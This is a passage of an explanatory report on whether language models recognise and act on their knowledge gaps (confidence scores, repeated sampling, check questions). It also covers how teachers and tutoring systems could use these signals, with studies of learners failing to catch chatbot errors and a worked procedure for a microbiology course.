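Guessing also seems to depend heavily on how developers train a model to respond. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the older set of questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Such a large drop with little change in knowledge suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol often answered when it could have declined. The 51% isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

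### Do models act on what they know about themselves?

The delegate game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* gave some evidence that models can use their uncertainty to decide when to pass a question on, but other tests show that they often don't. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas, and called an area weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then faced two-part practical tasks, with each part requiring a different skill, and could go ahead alone, defer or use a tool. Wang counted how often a model went ahead on a part in a weak area and got it wrong.

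| What the model had | Confident failures in weak areas |
|---|---|
| No information about its results | 60.0% |
| Its own results | 60.5% |
| Its own results and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program that decided for it | 14.3% |

Telling a model how badly it did in a subject made no difference, and giving it an instruction helped only a little. The large improvement came when a program made the decision instead of the model. The paper's table shows a 76% fall in silent failures, but elsewhere the paper implies a smaller, still substantial fall of 62%, from about 562 per 1,000 tasks to about 214.

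The program also interfered unnecessarily. Of the parts it took away, the models would have got 38.7% right by themselves. The failure rate assumes that whoever takes over always succeeds. When Wang used a helper that was right only half the time, the share of tasks done correctly still rose, from 37.3% to 47.5%.

Wang concludes that models know their weaknesses but don't act on them. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because it identified weak areas from graded answers rather than the models' own judgements, so the program was acting on measured accuracy. Wang also treats the gap between a model's accuracy when it places a bet and when it answers freely as a sign of overconfidence. But the paper's formula uses the absolute difference, which can't be negative, so a positive gap in every model is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

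Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had nine models rate their chance of success before and after solving each problem. The models did better on problems where their confidence was higher, but the amount of reasoning they wrote didn't consistently rise or fall with their confidence. This may be reasonable, since extra effort is wasted on a problem that a model can't solve.

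The researchers then built a program to act on the scores. It worked in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a problem and rated how likely it was to know the answer, without working on it.
2. It solved the problem and rated its confidence in the result.
3. A simple rule, which the researchers had fitted to the model's results on 100 other problems, used both scores to accept the answer or order another attempt. The new attempt could see the earlier answers and the reasons for doubt, but not the earlier working.
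4. If there were several attempts, a final step chose one of them without seeing the confidence scores.

Accuracy on 1,859 science, programming and image problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The program made an average of 2.4 attempts per problem, which raised the cost from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them cost $1.42 and reached 53.7%. The program therefore seems to have used the confidence scores to put extra attempts where they helped most, although some of the gain may have come from the better guidance it gave each new attempt.

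The scores were less useful for comparing attempts at the same problem. They varied little between attempts and didn't reliably identify the best answer, so the researchers hid them in the last step. This fits the evidence that a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general.

A second attempt can fix an error in reasoning, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, so looking things up is a better response to a knowledge gap. In a small experiment by Mosolova and Seddah, a search tool raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the French quiz questions from 47% to 79%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51% to 63%. Newer models may be better at both searching and recalling.

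### Repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, a program asks the same question several times in separate conversations and flags the answer if the replies disagree, so the model doesn't have to judge itself. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's error when it gave three different dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as it may with a popular misconception. It also takes five or ten calls per answer, so it suits a few important questions better than a whole conversation.

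Repeated sampling works about as well as self-assessment. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, pairwise comparisons were only slightly better than repeated sampling on average. Wang compared repeated sampling with a confidence cut-off in the MIRROR tasks, with the same share of the work handed over under each method. Failures in weak areas fell to 32.3% with repeated sampling and 31.7% with the cut-off.

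Handing over every part in a weak area was guaranteed to reduce the failures to zero, because the comparison counts only failures in weak areas and a model can't fail on a part it never attempts. This makes topic flags look far better than flags on single answers. The other two methods also got no credit for catching mistakes in strong areas. It would be fairer to compare all the wrong answers that each method missed.

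### Asking a question with a known answer

A teacher can also ask the model an easily checked question about a topic, with web search switched off, and flag the topic if the answer is wrong. This requires no confidence scores or rankings. The next table applies this method to the 100 topics in the earlier example. It assumes that the check questions are as hard as the students' questions and that the model's mistakes on them are independent.

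| Flag a topic if | Gaps caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails one check question | 8.0 | 6.4 | 87.5% |
| It fails either of two | 12.8 | 12.3 | 88.9% |
| It fails any of three | 15.7 | 17.7 | 89.9% |
| It ranks the topic among its lowest 30 | 14 | 16 | 89.3% |

In this example, three check questions per topic work about as well as the ranking, but they require 300 graded answers, compared with 200 to find the ranking's cut-off. This difference grows with the number of topics. With 1,000 topics, the check questions would require 3,000 graded answers, but about 200 could still be enough to find the cut-off.

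If the check question is much easier than what students ask, the model may pass the check on topics where it is unreliable. The French quiz results suggest that even easy questions can expose a topic a model doesn't know at all. A multiple-choice question is a poor check because a model guessing among four answers will pass a quarter of the time.

### Which combinations have researchers tested?

Check questions test a model's knowledge of the topic, while repeated sampling tests a particular answer, so the two should complement each other. An engineer tried them together in an informal test of 640 questions on four models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Half were check questions about the winning score in a sports league's final, with search switched off. The other half asked for the league's total playing time in a season, five times in separate conversations, with search switched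 on. When the engineer excluded cases in which a model declined the check question, agreement between the five answers predicted their accuracy almost perfectly (R² of 0.995), while stated confidence hardly predicted it (R² of 0.02).

That result is much less general than it looks, because all the main questions were versions of a single question about eight sports leagues. Accuracy meant how close a number was to the true figure. If four of five answers are right and one is far off, that one lowers both the average accuracy and the agreement among the answers, so the two would rise and fall together whatever the model knew. The fit was already close (0.94) before the check questions removed any cases. Declining to answer was also an uneven signal, because Gemini 3 Flash never declined. The main questions also didn't test what the models could recall, because search was switched on.

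Other researchers have combined signals about single answers. Cao and colleagues used confidence scores from before and after answering. In one of their published diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.757 with both scores and 0.745 with only the score from after answering, so the earlier score added little. Ni and colleagues got a larger gain by adding popularity counts to answer probabilities. Min and colleagues used counts to decide when a model should look something up, but didn't combine them with the model's stated confidence.

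None of these studies started with a model's own ranking of topics. One could flag the lowest-ranked topics first, then use confidence or repeated sampling to look for mistakes on the others. In the 100-topic example, 752 of the 7,000 answers on those other topics would be wrong. If the second step caught half of them and also flagged 20% of the right answers, about 7% of the unflagged answers would still be wrong.

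## How could teachers and tutoring systems use these signals?

A teacher could use a model's ranking of course topics by familiarity to decide where to check its answers, and a tutoring system could consult a textbook on the lowest-ranked topics. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but not all of it. These checks matter more in education than elsewhere because learners often can't spot a wrong answer themselves.

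### Why learners miss errors

A student usually asks about a topic because they don't know it yet, which also makes the answer hard to check. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the false answers that computer engineering students caught were mostly about coding and other technical subjects, which they already knew. Many students also expect models to be accurate. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% of 52 physics students agreed that language models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy. They are probably right about current models, but the same trust could mislead them on a topic the model has learned little about.

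Fluent explanations make the problem worse. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini and estimated the chance that each was right. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than chance.

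People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers may have exaggerated this by picking questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. The two models that answered them got only 50% and 55% right, so trust that was reasonable for ordinary questions would have been too high for these.

The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at this either. People did improve when the wording matched the model's hidden confidence, for example when an unlikely answer began with "I am not sure". But their own answers didn't improve, because they had no better answers to replace the ones they doubted. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the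 time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 reasoning and data questions. Two-thirds of the students could consult GPT-5.4 before giving a final answer, and its advice was wrong a third of the time. When the advice was wrong, students who simply consulted the model gave the answer it recommended 62.4% of the time. The rate was 39.7% among students who first had to give their own reason for the answer, say which part of the model's explanation rested on evidence, and say what would make them reject its advice.

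Some of these students may have chosen the same wrong answer before they asked the model. Ren's figures also conflict with each other. In the group without the extra prompts, 59% of final answers reportedly matched the model's advice and 72% were right. If students followed as much wrong advice as Ren reports, at most about 51% of their answers could have been right. The prompts may well have helped, but how much is uncertain.

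Yan (2026) tested a simpler precaution with 240 trainee teachers (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). Those who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were less swayed by misleading advice.

### What wrong answers cost

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built an introductory statistics chatbot that was programmed to make factual errors. The 177 learners could check its answers in an online textbook or a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university press release. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared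 with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them. All learners could also use the chatbot during practice, so part of the drop may come from copying its answers rather than from learning something false. Learners with less prior knowledge had larger drops, and those who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues tested 252 learners on 12 maths problems. Three groups got AI-written feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a fourth group got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who had none. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and spent more time working through them. The group with half-wrong feedback showed no significant gain, which is more worrying because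 real chatbots also mix right and wrong answers.

Learners catch more errors when their task is to look for them. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) asked 639 undergraduates to find 12 errors planted in an AI-written report. The students found 54% on average. Those who had spent four rounds evaluating and revising complete AI drafts found 61%, compared with 51% for those who had written without AI. Students' satisfaction with their own work was almost unrelated to how many errors they caught.

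Subject knowledge also seems to help students spot a model's errors. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) reports a study in which 38 engineering students judged two right and two wrong solutions from GPT-5.1. The students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electromagnetism, the subjects of the problems. They accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions, but they also rejected 21.1% of the right ones. The study is small, and its participants knew that some solutions might be wrong, so they were probably more alert than students usually are when revising.

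### An example from microbiology

In *Assessment of the efficacy of ChatGPT responses to bacterial species-specific questions*, Dinasha, Nissanka and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT on 15 bacterial species chosen for their importance in Sri Lankan epidemics and in medical courses. They asked each version 18 kinds of question about each species, with each question worded three ways, from vague to precise, for a total of 810 questions per version.

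| Result | GPT-3.5, February 2024 | GPT-4.1 mini, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40.4% | 56.3% |
| Mixed or incomplete | 58.1% | 43.2% |
| Inaccurate | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Average score out of 5, vague wording | 3.08 | 3.75 |
| Average score out of 5, precise wording | 4.46 | 4.65 |

The scores depend on how many expected keywords each answer contained. An answer with all of them counted as accurate, and an answer with none counted as inaccurate. A short, correct answer could therefore count as incomplete, and an answer that made a false statement could avoid the "inaccurate" label if it contained some of the keywords. A microbiologist checked the classifications, but they still mainly measure completeness.

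Precise wording raised GPT-3.5's average score by 1.38 points, while switching to the newer model raised the score on vague questions by only 0.67. Part of the wording effect comes from the questions themselves. One vague question asked how to identify *Streptococcus*, a whole genus, so it didn't call for details of a particular species. But students who are new to a subject do ask vague questions, and a teacher who tests a chatbot only with precise ones may overestimate the quality of the answers students will see.

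### A procedure for one course

Suppose a microbiology course covers 47 topics, most of them individual species. The teacher could combine anchored ranking with check questions:

1. The teacher picks seven reference topics, from *E. coli* to a recently described species, and rates how well the model knows each. Grading a few answers first would make these ratings more reliable.
2. A program asks the model to compare each of the other 40 topics with all seven references, in both orders. This takes 560 short prompts.
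3. The teacher asks three check questions about each of the 12 lowest-placed topics, with web search switched off and in the kind of wording students use.
4. If the model fails any of the three, the system treats the topic as a gap. It then answers students' questions from course texts, uses a special prompt or passes them to a person.

Suppose eight of the 40 topics are gaps, and six of those are among the 12 lowest-placed. If the model gets 60% of questions right on gaps and 92% on other topics, the teacher could expect these results:

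| Method | Answers to grade | Gaps caught, of 8 | False alarms, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all 12 lowest-placed topics | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask check questions on those 12 | 36 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Ask check questions on all 40 | 120 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

Check questions on the lowest-placed topics remove most of the false alarms, but they also wrongly clear some topics with real gaps. They are worth asking if a flag takes up a person's time. If the system only adds a textbook chapter to the prompt, the teacher could skip the questions and flag all 12 topics. Checking a few high-placed topics would still be sensible, because a ranking based on fame can miss a gap in a famous subject.

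Some errors don't depend on the topic. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a mock statistics exam in which a model gave faulty feedback on many tasks. Two tasks on different topics had more than 30 faulty replies each, while no other task had more than 15. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions and asked each question 100 times. It was always right on 11 and always wrong on three. A teacher who checked the model with a question from either group would misjudge how well it knows mechanics. On two of the three questions it always got wrong, the model gave the same answer all 100 times, so repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the error.

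### Which steps have researchers tested?

Deshpande and colleagues tested anchored ranking against expert ratings, but those ratings don't show whether the lowest-ranked topics are the ones a model gets wrong. Evidence for using check questions to flag topics is still informal.

Of the remedies, looking things up has the most direct support, from Mosolova and Seddah's small experiment with a search tool. They didn't test course texts, which might work as well if they contain the answer.

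Deshpande and colleagues suggested special prompts for topics a model is less familiar with. Teachers already configure chatbots for their own courses. *EduWild* (2026) includes one that guides physics students through problems step by step and another that teaches nursing students about clinical procedures. A prompt can instruct a model to keep to the course text or flag uncertain answers, but it can't supply a missing fact unless the teacher includes that fact in the prompt.

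Human review has worked in real classrooms. In the British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. A review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, and students' immediate results were similar to those of students who had only human tutors. That is too few errors to tell how many a tutor would catch on topics the model knows badly.

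The full sequence is therefore a proposal, and a teacher who tries it should grade some answers on unflagged topics to see what it misses.

The placements, check results, cut-offs and the teacher's ratings of the references go out of date when the model version changes. In the microbiology study, the share of accurate answers rose by 16 percentage points between the two versions. The teacher can reuse the topic list, course texts and check questions, so repeating the procedure takes less work than setting it up. The teacher should record which version the results apply to, because a company may change the model behind a chatbot during the school year.

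### Who should get the warning?

A general warning about AI mistakes may change what students do without making them check the answers. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one with 252 Japanese seventh-graders in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026). Some students read that their maths tutor "can make mistakes", while the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned students requested 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but the two groups' error rates and time per step did not differ significantly.

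Asking a tutor for more hints is an odd way to guard against that tutor's mistakes. Students may have asked because they wanted clarification, or because the warning made them less sure of themselves. The fox's hints were always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether the warning helped students catch errors. Many students missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers reported no learning results.

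Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that uncertainty signals need to be more credible, and that learners need support to keep working when they stop using the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other resources more often.

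These results favour having the system look up a flagged topic before it answers, which requires no judgement from the student. If it finds nothing useful, it should say so, much as *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends for a system that can't tell whether a student's solution is correct.

The teacher should get the list of flagged topics, because a teacher can change how the class uses the chatbot. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests in the Stevens release that a chatbot may be better for later revision than for students' first encounter with a concept. Students should get a warning when the system can't resolve the doubt, preferably with a textbook page to read or a person to ask. A warning alone leaves them like the participants in the trust experiments, who doubted an answer but couldn't improve on it.

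The number of warnings matters too. If every reply carries the same warning, students can't tell which replies to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and students judge them as Deutsch and Oca's engineers did. They would reject about nine of the ten wrong answers, but also 19 of the 90 right ones. As the chatbot becomes more accurate, a larger share of the rejected answers will be right.

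If warnings are rare, students may assume that every unmarked answer is correct. A teacher could tell them how often unmarked answers were wrong in the graded sample. The teacher could also track how often students open the suggested page after a warning. If they stop opening it, the system may be warning them too often.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy in class

Students can also test a chatbot's confidence themselves. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an exercise for pairs or small groups. Each group asks a chatbot two questions on established course material, such as whether Wilhelm Wundt started the first psychology laboratory, and two on topics that are still debated, such as whether watching television before bed disturbs sleep. The students ask for a confidence rating with each answer,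 then plot estimated accuracy against confidence. They also discuss how much doubt the chatbot expressed before they asked for a rating.

The debated questions are good for that discussion but hard to plot, because they have no agreed answer to grade against. Four answers per group are also too few to judge calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. A chatbot with those averages is overconfident overall, but it would get all four answers right in about 39% of groups, and those groups' plots would make it look underconfident.

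The class should therefore combine its results. With 100 graded answers, the measured accuracy would still be uncertain by about eight points either way, so a nine-point gap would be barely detectable. Harder questions should make the gap easier to see, because overconfidence rises with difficulty. Open questions also work better than true-or-false ones, whose answers are easy to guess.

A teacher could extend the exercise by having the chatbot rank the course topics first. Half the groups could then ask about the topics it placed highest and the other half about those it placed lowest, using questions of similar difficulty. If the chatbot does about equally well on both sets of topics, the teacher shouldn't rely on its ranking to decide which topics to check.
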